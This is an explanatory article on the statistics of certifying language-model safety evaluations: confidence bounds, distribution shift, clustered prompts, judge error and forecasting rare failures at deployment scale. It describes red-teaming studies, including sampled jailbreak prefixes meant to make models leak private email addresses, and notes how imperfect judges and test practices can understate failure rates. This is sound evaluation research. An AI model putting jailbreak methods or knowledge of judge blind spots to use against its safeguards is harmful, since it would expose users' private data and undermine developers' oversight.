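# Information-theoretic generalization bounds for held-out safety evaluations

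## What would it take for a test score to certify deployed behaviour?

In statistical learning theory, a generalization bound is a mathematical limit on the gap between a model's failure rate on a sample of data and its failure rate on the distribution that produced the sample. Such bounds matter for AI safety because developers test a model on a limited set of prompts before release and treat the result as a forecast of its behaviour in use. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues explain in *Generalization Bounds* (2023) that a bound certifies performance on new data only if its assumptions hold. For safety evaluations, the most doubtful assumption is that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution.

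Suppose a chat model has given no unsafe response to 1,000 test prompts. The prompts are a held-out set, because the developers did not use them to train the model or to choose this version over another. The model will soon answer a million prompts a day, and the developers want to know what share of those answers will be unsafe.

### What the score measures

A prompt here means everything the model receives before it answers: the user's latest message, the earlier conversation, the developer's standing instructions and any output from tools. Someone must also define which responses count as unsafe. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), for instance, includes toxic language, disclosure of private or sensitive information, and deepfakes that defame individuals. Because people cannot read every response, developers usually have a second model, the judge,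 apply the definition. The score is the share of responses that the judge labels unsafe, in this case 0 out of 1,000.

Mistakes by the judge that labels responses carry over into any guarantee based on those labels. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note that the guarantees from *BEAVER*, their tool for verifying language models, are relative to whatever rule decides which responses are harmful. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) make the same caveat about their misbehaviour rates, which come from fixed and possibly imperfect graders. If a judge misses one in five unsafe responses and raises no false alarms, the true failure rate is 1.25 times the labelled one, and adding test prompts does not correct this. Developers can test the judge separately. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge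 guardrails* (2026) derives an upper limit on the share of attacks that a judge misses, using examples that were not used to design the judge's instructions.

Test prompts come from a source such as a team of writers, a program that generates them or a log of past conversations. The evaluation distribution, D_eval, is the probability distribution of prompts from that source. The deployment distribution, D_dep, is the distribution of prompts and contexts that the model receives in use. The failure rates R_eval and R_dep are the probabilities of an unsafe response to a random prompt from D_eval and D_dep, respectively. Learning theorists call these rates "risks". The test score is an estimate of R_eval, which developers never observe directly.

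Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so each prompt x has its own probability p(x) of producing an unsafe response, and R_eval is the average of p(x) over D_eval. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that p(x) generally can't be computed exactly, because the number of possible responses is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length. The average also doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing an unsafe response, or that one prompt in a thousand always produces one while the rest never do.

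### Sampling error and distribution shift

The error in using the score as a forecast splits into two parts:

R_dep − score = (R_dep − R_eval) + (R_eval − score)

This holds without any assumptions because the R_eval terms cancel. The difference R_dep − R_eval comes from distribution shift, meaning any difference between D_eval and D_dep. The difference R_eval − score is sampling error, which arises because the developers tried 1,000 prompts rather than every prompt D_eval could produce.

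Suppose the chat model's true rates are R_eval = 0.1% and R_dep = 0.5%. It would get through 1,000 independent test prompts without a failure about 37% of the time, so the perfect score would not be very surprising. The forecast of 0% would be too low by 0.5 percentage points, with 0.1 due to sampling error and 0.4 due to distribution shift. At a million prompts a day, the model would give about 5,000 unsafe responses daily.

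A larger test reduces only the sampling error. The typical distance between the score and R_eval is √(R_eval(1 − R_eval)/n), where n is the number of prompts. This is 0.1 percentage points at n = 1,000 and 0.01 at n = 100,000. The 0.4-point gap from distribution shift does not change, because the additional prompts also come from D_eval.

There are good reasons to expect D_eval to differ from D_dep. Williams and colleagues describe the usual pre-release test set as a mix of synthetic, handwritten and real prompts that developers selected for being difficult, high in severity or adversarial. Such a set is useful for stress-testing, but its failure rate may be far above the rate in ordinary use, or below it if the set leaves out the situations in which the model goes wrong. As a remedy, Williams and colleagues studied taking conversations from an earlier deployment and having the new model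 write the next response. Coverage then depends largely on sampling enough conversations and having a judge sensitive enough to spot the failures in them. Some shift remains, because users' prompts change over time and the test environment may not reproduce the tools and software of the live product. These two effects can bias the forecast in opposite directions and partly cancel, so an accurate forecast is weak evidence that D_eval and D_dep match.

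Engineers test a self-driving car within an "operational design domain", a stated range of places, weather, roads and traffic, and need further evidence before extending the result to other conditions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that claims about any deployed AI system should likewise include the domain in which they hold. By that standard, "no failures in 1,000 prompts" is an incomplete result until the developers say where the prompts came from.

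Sampling error is the part that mathematics can control, under two conditions. One is that the prompts are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same distribution. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) describes this as the only assumption that nobody can verify, and all its results depend on it. It gives the example of forecasting rain, where days are roughly independent only if they are well separated. Test prompts can be dependent too. If the 1,000 prompts are really 100 scenarios in ten wordings each, the model's answers within a scenario will tend to agree, and the test may carry little more evidence than 100 prompts would.

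The other condition is that the developers fixed the model before the test prompts could influence it. If they train on the prompts, or test many versions and keep the one with the best score, the score improves more than R_eval does and sampling error grows. Gorriz (2026) points out in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* that an accuracy figure is an average that does not show its own uncertainty, and that a model's error on the data used to fit it tends to understate its error on new data. A score of 0% looks the same whether the prompts were fresh or the developers had consulted them for months. Fresh test sets are also uncommon. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that somebody else has probably already used any test data the evaluators did not make themselves.

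### What a certificate means

A certificate is an upper limit U on a failure rate, together with a stated probability that the limit holds. Developers choose β, the chance of error they are willing to accept, and compute U from the score so that

Pr(R_eval ≤ U) ≥ 1 − β.

With β = 5% and no failures in 1,000 prompts, the limit is about 0.3%.

The probability refers to the draw of the test prompts. R_eval is fixed, but U depends on which 1,000 prompts are drawn. If the developers repeated the test many times with fresh prompts, U would fall below R_eval in at most 5% of the repetitions.

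The 95% is the minimum share of tests in which the certified limit is correct, not the probability that this chat model's failure rate is below 0.3%. Suppose that of every 100 models a laboratory trains, 98 have an R_eval of 0.5% and two have an R_eval of 0.01%. A model of the worse kind passes 1,000 prompts without failure only 0.7% of the time, and a model of the better kind 90% of the time. But the worse kind is so common that it produces about a quarter of all the perfect scores, and the 0.3% limit is false for all of those models. The certificate is still valid, because its limit is correct in at least 95% of tests of either kind of model. To get a probability for one particular model, the developers would also have to assume how common good and bad models are.

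Even with a certificate, a model can fail often on particular prompts, because R_eval is an average. Users can also resend a prompt. If the attempts are independent, a prompt with p(x) = 0.1% takes 1,000 attempts on average to produce an unsafe response. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore bound the probability for each prompt separately, by exploring the model's most likely responses, before drawing conclusions about a distribution of prompts. They call a prompt "risky" if its chance of a violating response exceeds a threshold. Across five open models and three safety tasks, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their test distribution were risky. They suggest that a company adopting one of these models can recompute the figure for the distribution of prompts it will serve.

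### Three measures from information theory

Extending a certificate to data that shaped the model requires measuring how much the model depends on that data, and extending it to prompts from a different distribution requires measuring how much the two distributions differ. Three quantities provide most of these measurements, and coin examples are enough to illustrate them.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A fair coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and a biased coin with probability 0.9, so the total variation between them is 0.4. Total variation ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same outcome. An unsafe response is an event, so if the total variation between D_eval and D_dep is 0.01, R_eval and R_dep differ by at most one percentage point.

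The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q), is the average of ln(P/Q) over outcomes from P. For the biased coin relative to the fair one, it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.693 nats). This is the average evidence per flip that the coin is biased, when the coin is in fact biased. After ten flips the evidence averages 3.7 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 40 to 1. The divergence of the fair coin relative to the biased one is 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not symmetric, as an ordinary distance would be. It is infinite when P can produce something that Q cannot. A single kind of prompt that occurs in deployment but never in the evaluation source therefore makes D(D_dep‖D_eval) infinite, however rare the prompt is, while the total variation may stay small. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is never more than √(D(P‖Q)/2),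 which for the biased coin relative to the fair one gives 0.43, compared with the actual 0.4.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose somebody flips a fair coin out of sight, and a witness who is right 90% of the time reports the result. The uncertainty about the flip is 1 bit before the report and 0.47 bits after it, so the mutual information between flip and report is 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats. This matches the KL divergence above because the report moves the probabilities from 50-50 to 90-10, and mutual information is the average KL divergence of such moves. If the witness guessed at random, the mutual information would be zero.

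### Two families of bound

Langford divides generalization bounds by whether the examples used to test a model also helped to choose it. Held-out bounds apply to a fixed model and fresh data. The proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) starts with an arbitrary fixed model. Each test example then behaves like a flip of the same biased coin, with failure as heads, so standard results on coin flips limit how far the observed failure rate can differ from the true rate. The proof then substitutes the trained model for the arbitrary one, which is valid because the held-out data played no part in producing it. The calculation does not use the model's size or training method, so the limit for the chat model would be the same whether it had a thousand parameters or a trillion.

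Information-theoretic bounds cover the case where the data did shape the model, by limiting how much of the data the model can have absorbed. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, treat learning as a noisy channel with a dataset S going in and a model W coming out. When each response counts as either 0 or 1, their result is

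|average generalization gap| ≤ √(I(S;W) / 2n),

where the generalization gap is the difference between the failure rate on the distribution and the failure rate on the sample, and I(S;W) is the mutual information in nats. The proof compares the real situation with an imaginary one in which the model meets a dataset that had no influence on it. The coin-flip results hold in the imaginary situation, and the mutual information is the price of moving from there back to the real one.

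If the developers had two finished versions of the chat model and used the 1,000 prompts to choose between them, the choice would convey at most 1 bit (0.693 nats) about the prompts, and the bound would allow an average gap of up to 1.9 percentage points. That is large for a single bit, but it is a worst case, and the real gap may be far smaller. Once the mutual information reaches 2 nats per prompt, just under 3 bits, the bound is vacuous because it allows a gap of 100 percentage points.

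The formula also applies to an average over many possible datasets, whereas developers have only one. Even when I(S;W) is zero, a single test can mislead, and Xu and Raginsky use the ordinary sample-size calculation for a fixed model. PAC-Bayes bounds are closer to what developers need because they hold with high probability for the dataset at hand. They replace mutual information with the KL divergence between the distribution of models that training produces and a "prior" distribution fixed before anyone saw the data. Simeone and Romano note in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) that, with the best prior, this divergence is on average equal to the mutual information.

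In their basic form, both families assume that the sample and the future prompts come from one distribution, so they limit only R_eval − score. When the target distribution differs, Hellström and colleagues add a separate allowance, which is √(D(D_dep‖D_eval)/2) for failures counted as 0 or 1. This replaces R_dep − R_eval in the split of the forecast error. To calculate it, the chat model's developers would need to know how users' prompts will differ from their 1,000 test prompts, and the test contains no information about that.

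## What does a fresh held-out sample prove when test and deployment prompts match?

If D_eval and D_dep are the same distribution, R_eval and R_dep are the same number, R, and sampling error is the only error in the forecast. The bounds on R here are split-sample bounds, because the developers use one part of their data to shape the model and another part only to test it.

The model must also be frozen. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, require the weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and prompt distribution to stay the same between certification and deployment. The decoding procedure is the rule a model uses to pick each word, and its "temperature" setting controls how random the choice is. In one example from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, a model's sampled responses to a single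 prompt included no harmful ones at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. A certificate computed at the lower setting would not cover a product that runs at the higher one. Lamb and colleagues allow the prompt distribution to include adversarial and multi-turn prompts, provided that the test and deployment samples both come from it.

### Three limits from one count

The number of failures a frozen model produces on n independent prompts follows a binomial distribution with n trials and failure probability R, even if the model fails much more often on some prompts than on others. All three limits below start from this fact.

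Hoeffding's inequality (1963) is the simplest. Let X be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds a level t with probability at most its mean divided by t. Applied to an exponential of the error, for any λ > 0, it gives

Pr(R − score ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λnε) · (E[e^(λ(R − X))])^n.

The expectation appears to the power n because the prompts are independent. Hoeffding showed that this expectation is at most e^(λ²/8) for any outcome between 0 and 1. Choosing λ = 4ε makes the right-hand side as small as possible, namely e^(−2nε²). Setting that equal to β and solving for ε gives a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − β:

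R ≤ score + √(ln(1/β) / 2n).

For 1,000 prompts and β = 5%, the allowance is 3.9 percentage points. The chat model with no failures therefore has a failure-rate limit of 3.9%, or 39,000 unsafe responses per million.

This is loose because the factor e^(λ²/8) has to cover the most variable coin, a fair one, and a coin that lands heads once in a thousand flips varies much less. Computing the expectation exactly for a coin of bias R, and again choosing the best λ, gives a sharper inequality. For any q below R,

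Pr(score ≤ q) ≤ e^(−n·kl(q‖R)), where kl(q‖R) = q ln(q/R) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − R)).

The binary KL, kl(q‖R), is the KL divergence of a coin with bias q relative to a coin with bias R. The certified limit is the largest R for which kl(score‖R) ≤ ln(1/β)/n. This value has no simple formula in general, so a computer finds it by numerical search, which is called inverting the binary KL. Applying Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖R) ≥ 2(R − q)², to the same condition gives Hoeffding's limit.

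The Clopper–Pearson limit (1934) skips the inequalities and uses the binomial probabilities themselves. After f failures, the limit U is the failure rate at which f or fewer failures would have probability exactly β:

Σ (from i = 0 to f) C(n, i) · U^i · (1 − U)^(n − i) = β.

U falls below the true R only if the count is so low that a model with rate R would produce it, or a lower one, with probability less than β. All such counts together have probability less than β, so the limit is too low with at most that probability.

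| Failures in 1,000 prompts | Hoeffding | Binary KL | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 3.97% | 0.57% | 0.47% |
| 10 | 4.87% | 1.98% | 1.69% |

When the sample contains no failures, the binary KL and Clopper–Pearson upper limits both reduce to (1 − U)^n = β, so U = 1 − β^(1/n). For the chat model, U is 0.30%, which still allows for about 3,000 unsafe responses per million prompts.

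A more sophisticated formula would not lower this figure. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) describes the binomial limit as tight among test-set bounds for outcomes of 0 or 1. Suppose a rule reported a limit of 0.25% after a run with no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.28% would produce such a run 6% of the time, so the rule would be wrong about that model more often than the allowed 5%.

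These limits don't depend on the model's size or training, so developers can use them for any model, including one that they can reach only through an interface. However, Lamb and colleagues point out that a bound that depends only on held-out performance and sample size offers little insight into why a model generalizes. The limits are still hard to improve on as certificates. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) compares these classical inequalities with PAC-Bayes bounds from the "randomized-subsample" setting, in which chance decides which half of a double-sized dataset trains the model. If n test examples are available, the classical inequalities are always tighter. Langford argued in 2005 that researchers should report classification results with the test-set bound instead of their usual method.

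### Error bars in current practice

Most published error bars for language models use a different calculation, the normal approximation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, √(score(1 − score)/n), and taking 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score as a 95% interval. With no failures the standard error is zero, so the interval for the chat model would run from 0% to 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using the method on small tests, both for this reason and because its intervals miss the true success rate too often. In their simulations with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Small tests are common because benchmarks that need expert labels often have only tens or hundreds of questions per task.

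Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide in practice and prefer either the Wilson interval, an improved approximation, or Bayesian intervals. Their advice suits someone who wants error bars that are right on average across many models, but it suits a certificate less well. The one-sided Wilson limit after 1,000 clean prompts is 0.27%, and for the model with a true rate of 0.28%, the limit again falls below the true rate more than 5% of the time. If all failure rates from 0% to 100% are treated as equally likely at the start, the Bayesian limit is 0.30%, practically the same as Clopper–Pearson.

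The upper limit also depends on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided and on which prompts count toward n. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* uses two-sided intervals, which divide β between an upper and a lower limit. At 95% confidence, this would make the chat model's upper limit 0.37%. The count n should include only prompts on which the failure could occur. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* applies Clopper–Pearson to missed attacks and counts only the malicious examples in the certification data. If 100 of 1,000 test prompts are attacks and the guardrail catches them all, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its rate of missed attacks is 3.0%.

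### The rule of three

For small U, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so the zero-failure equation (1 − U)^n = β gives U ≈ ln(1/β)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/β) is ln 20, or about 2.996, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is well known in medicine, where researchers have to describe the risk of complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with a seminal discussion, which stressed that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

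The rule also gives the test size that a claim needs. For software that flags AI-written text, *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that an auditor needs 2,995 human-written documents without a false alarm to certify a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. To certify that the chat model fails less than once in a million prompts, its developers would need about 3 million prompts without a failure, or three days of its expected traffic. Forecasting such rare failures from a smaller test requires a further assumption about how failure probabilities vary across prompts.

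Raising the confidence level takes comparatively few extra prompts. Going from 95% to 99.9% raises the requirement from 3.0 to 6.9 million, because the requirement depends on β only through its logarithm. Even a model whose true failure rate is one in ten million, a tenth of the claimed rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million prompts. To have a 95% chance of no failures, it would need a rate of about one in 58 million. If the developers plan a larger test that tolerates one failure, they need about 4.7 million prompts.

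Evaluators also have to fix the number of prompts before seeing results. Suppose a team abandons any run that contains a failure and starts again with 1,000 new prompts. A model with R = 0.5% gets a clean run 0.7% of the time, so the team would get one after about 150 attempts on average, and the 0.3% limit it then reported would be false. *Two Conformal Constructions* notes that an audit whose stopping point depends on its outcomes needs a sequential procedure, which gives a limit that stays valid when the data are checked repeatedly.

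### Prompts that share a source

Real test sets often contain groups of related prompts, such as several wordings of one scenario or one template filled with different names and places. The same audit analysis warns that documents with a shared author or "prompt lineage" can invalidate the binomial model. The score is still correct on average if the scenarios are drawn at random and the wordings are representative of deployment, but it is less precise than its sample size implies.

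Suppose the n prompts come in independent groups, or clusters, of k prompts each, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts in the same cluster. Each outcome has variance R(1 − R). The variance of the score is the sum of all n variances and all the covariances between different prompts, divided by n². Each prompt has k − 1 partners in its cluster and shares a covariance of ρR(1 − R) with each of them. The total is

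Var(score) = [R(1 − R)/n] · [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

An independent sample would have the same variance if its size were

n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

When ρ = 0, n_eff is the number of prompts. When ρ = 1, all prompts in a cluster succeed or fail together, so n_eff is the number of clusters.

Developers can estimate the effect from test results with clustered standard errors, a method that Miller brought over from the social sciences. It adds to the usual squared standard error the term

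(1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s̄ is the average score and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions in the same cluster. If questions in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the error bar widens.

Miller computed ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on several benchmarks. MGSM has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each. Its ordinary standard error was 0.86 percentage points and its clustered one 1.62, a ratio of 1.88. Squaring the ratio gives 1 + 9ρ = 3.5, so ρ is about 0.28 and the 2,500 questions carry as much information as roughly 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05 and the effective size about 1,000. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. The number of questions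 per passage is therefore not enough to predict how much clustering reduces the effective sample size.

If the chat model's 1,000 prompts were 100 scenarios in ten wordings each, and ρ were 0.28 as on MGSM, the effective size (n_eff) would be about 280, and the rule of three would give a limit of about 1.1% instead of 0.30%. This is approximate because n_eff matches only the variance, while Clopper–Pearson depends on the whole distribution of the count.

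The developers cannot estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every score equals the average, so every product in the sum and the clustered standard error are zero. Using a value of ρ from a mathematics benchmark would be a guess. The safe approach is to count scenarios by choosing one wording at random from each. This leaves 100 independent prompts without a failure, which certifies an upper limit of 3.0% on the failure rate. The other 900 answers cannot lower that limit without an assumption about ρ, since a model that always fails on 2.9% of scenarios and never on the rest would still pass the whole test 5% of the time.

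When the data include some failures, a statistical model of the clusters can do better. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, ordinary and clustered normal intervals both fell short of their stated coverage on small clustered tests. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters explicitly reached its stated coverage across sample sizes. The method's accuracy depends on its model of the clusters being roughly right.

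### Randomness over prompts and over responses

Asking the model the same prompt several times also creates clusters. Here the correlation has an exact meaning. Two responses to one prompt are independent once the prompt is fixed, so any correlation between them comes from the variation of p(x) across prompts:

ρ = Var(p(x)) / (R(1 − R)).

If every prompt has the same chance of an unsafe response, Var(p(x)) is zero and repeating a prompt is as informative as sampling a new one. Repeating a prompt adds no information when each prompt either always gets an unsafe response or never does, because ρ is then 1.

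Suppose the developers can collect 10,000 responses. If they use 10,000 different prompts once each and see no failures, they can certify a failure rate of at most 0.03%. If they instead use 1,000 prompts ten times each, they can certify only 0.30%, because the absence of failures doesn't rule out ρ = 1. For a fixed number of responses, new prompts are never worse than repeats, though repeats may be worthwhile when experts have to write each prompt by hand.

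Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides variance into "data noise", from the choice of questions, and "prediction noise", from the model's varying answers to one question. Averaging repeated answers reduces only prediction noise. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise when two models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing models question by question and averaging repeated answers cut the smallest detectable difference from about 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Questions that are hard for both models largely cancel out in these comparisons but not in a single model's failure rate, so the finding does not generally justify replacing new prompts with repeated answers in a certificate.

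The variance an error bar should include depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the listed questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. A forecast of deployed behaviour requires generalized accuracy. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the variation from sampling the questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

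The report's analysis of 22 models also shows that the balance between the two variances differs by task. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than others. When they judged whether arguments were logically valid, questions differed less and answers to the same question varied more, so repeats would help more on that task.

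At the extreme, an evaluator can spend the whole budget on one prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds* applies Clopper–Pearson this way, which gives bounds on p(x) for that prompt only. If no harmful response is sampled, the lower limit is zero, which is uninformative when the true probability is tiny but positive. The paper's alternative is to search the tree of possible responses, steering towards harmful ones, and add up the probabilities of those it finds. This sum cannot exceed p(x), so it is certain to be a valid lower limit even if the search misses many harmful responses.

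### Lumos: certifying against a written specification

Independence is easier to guarantee when a program draws the prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2025) presents a programming language for doing this. The user describes a space of situations as a graph, whose nodes might be questions, instructions or road conditions, and specifies the probability of choosing each node. Each run selects part of the graph, turns it into a prompt and sends the prompt to the model, and a judge scores the response. After n runs, Lumos computes a confidence limit using Clopper–Pearson or another method.

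One Lumos program tests three-turn conversations. Its graph contains questions that invite harmful answers and links those with similar meanings. Each run follows a path through three different questions and counts as safe only if all three responses are safe. The turns depend heavily on one another, but the guarantee still holds because each whole conversation is one observation and separate conversations are independent. The guarantee also requires that external tools carry nothing over between runs and do not change during the test. A judge model, for example, has to start a new session for each response.

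Lumos thus meets the i.i.d. condition by construction, but only for the distribution the user wrote down. That distribution may not resemble deployment, and small changes to it can matter. Chaudhary and colleagues tested two models that interpret images on simulated driving scenes, with 200 samples per specification. When asked whether a right turn was possible on a clear road, Qwen2-VL answered correctly with a probability between 78% and 88% in clear weather and between 3% and 10% in heavy rain, at 95% confidence. Across all the driving specifications, the intervals were 7 to 15 percentage points wide, which is narrow enough to reveal a failure of this size but far too wide to certify that a failure is rare.

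A second experiment tested whether models would reveal private email addresses, using ten base prompts built from the Enron email collection. For each prompt, Lumos sampled 50 jailbreaks, each a random mixture of instructions placed before the prompt to defeat the model's safety training. It then used the verification tool BEAVER to compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model would keep the address private. Because Lumos did not sample responses, the only remaining randomness came from the choice of jailbreaks.

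The resulting intervals were very wide. Averaged over the ten base prompts, the certified probability of a safe response was between 39% and 90% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and between 52% and 76% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Part of the width came from gaps between BEAVER's bounds, and much of the rest came from sampling only 50 jailbreaks per prompt. Clopper–Pearson does not apply because BEAVER returns probabilities, not yes-or-no outcomes. Lumos instead used the empirical Bernstein method, whose margin depends on how much the observed values vary. Even when all 50 values are identical, the margin is 7 ln(80)/(3 × 49), or 20.9 percentage points. This minimum margin accounts for the whole width of six of the ten Qwen intervals. With 500 jailbreaks per prompt, the minimum would have been 2.0 points.

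The bounds behind these averages also varied widely between prompts. For three of the Qwen base prompts, the certified safe probability was at most 21%, while for the other seven the lower bound was at least 54% and the upper bound was 100%. When Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one response per prompt, both models' intervals were 94% to 99%. They attribute the higher figures to the decoding procedure, because sampled responses reflect only the default settings, whereas BEAVER's bounds cover everything the model could generate.

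Reading several certificates together requires more confidence in each. With ten 95% limits, the probability that all ten hold is only guaranteed to be at least 50%, because their error probabilities may add up. To raise that guarantee to 95%, each limit should have β = 0.5%. If the chat model's developers tested ten categories of harm with 1,000 clean prompts in each, the smaller β would raise the limit for every category from 0.30% to 0.53%.

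## Can a small evaluation forecast failures that appear only at deployment scale?

The chat model's certified limit of 0.30% still allows 3,000 unsafe responses a day. Even when D_eval and D_dep are the same distribution, failures unseen in testing can become prominent in deployment because it is so much larger, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A count of zero unsafe responses treats all 1,000 prompts alike, although some may have come much closer than others to producing one. Developers can measure how close each prompt came and extrapolate from those measurements.

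### Elicitation probabilities

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given prompt produces an unsafe response its "elicitation probability", p(x). If a prompt's p(x) is 0.03%, a test that samples one response per prompt would almost certainly miss the failure on that prompt.

Small elicitation probabilities are common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five open models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely word at each step, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

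These probabilities add up over a large deployment. Across n independent prompts, the chance of at least one unsafe response is

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ)),

which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. If each of a million daily prompts had an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chat model would give one unsafe response a day on average. The chance of at least one would be 63% on any given day and 99.9% over a week.

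If the same risk were concentrated in a single prompt, anyone who found that prompt could repeat the failure at will. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the "worst-query risk", the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts, and the "behaviour frequency", the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%. The aggregate risk and the worst-query risk grow with n, but the failure rate R does not depend on it.

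### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

The method starts with estimates of the elicitation probabilities of m evaluation prompts. It converts each one to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)).

Elicitation probabilities of 0.01%, 1% and 50% have scores of −2.22, −1.53 and 0.37. The score grows without limit as the probability approaches 100%, so extrapolating it never gives a probability above 100%.

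The survival function S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. At the i-th highest score, the usual estimate of S is i/(m + 1). Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores by least squares,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

and extend it to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, where ln S = −ln n. Solving for that score gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and the formula p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns it back into a probability. The result is the forecast of the worst-query risk over n prompts.

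Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the maxima of large samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three types. For the Gumbel type, S(ψ) = 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(ψ − c)/s) and c and s are constants. Far out in the tail ε is tiny, so S is close to ε and ln S is close to −(ψ − c)/s, which is linear in ψ. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily as the logarithm of compute grows. They do not prove that elicitation scores are of the Gumbel type.

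The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chat model's developers estimated the elicitation probability of each of their 1,000 test prompts, and the ten highest were as follows.

| Rank | Elicitation probability, per million | Score ψ | ln S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | −1.80 | −6.91 |
| 2 | 1,200 | −1.91 | −6.22 |
| 3 | 600 | −2.00 | −5.81 |
| 4 | 250 | −2.12 | −5.52 |
| 5 | 200 | −2.14 | −5.30 |
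| 6 | 120 | −2.20 | −5.12 |
| 7 | 80 | −2.24 | −4.96 |
| 8 | 70 | −2.26 | −4.83 |
| 9 | 40 | −2.32 | −4.71 |
| 10 | 35 | −2.33 | −4.61 |

The ten probabilities add up to 0.5%, so one response to each of these prompts would almost certainly have included no unsafe responses. The least-squares line is ln S = −4.09ψ − 14.12. For a day's traffic of a million prompts, ln S is −13.82, which gives ψ = −0.07 and p = 0.34. The developers would therefore expect the worst prompt of the day to produce an unsafe response about one time in three, roughly 140 times as often as the worst prompt in the test. Based on the same line, one prompt in six million would have an elicitation probability above 50%, or about one every six days.

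A forecast from ten points is sensitive to each of them. If the highest elicitation probability had been 1,200 per million instead of 2,400, the forecast for the day's worst prompt would have been 0.27.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all of which date from 2024 and are now several generations old. For each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, another Claude model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to elicit instructions, which the researchers divided into small evaluation sets and large deployment sets. For most tests, they defined the elicitation probability as the chance that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing harmful information, which they could compute without sampling any responses.

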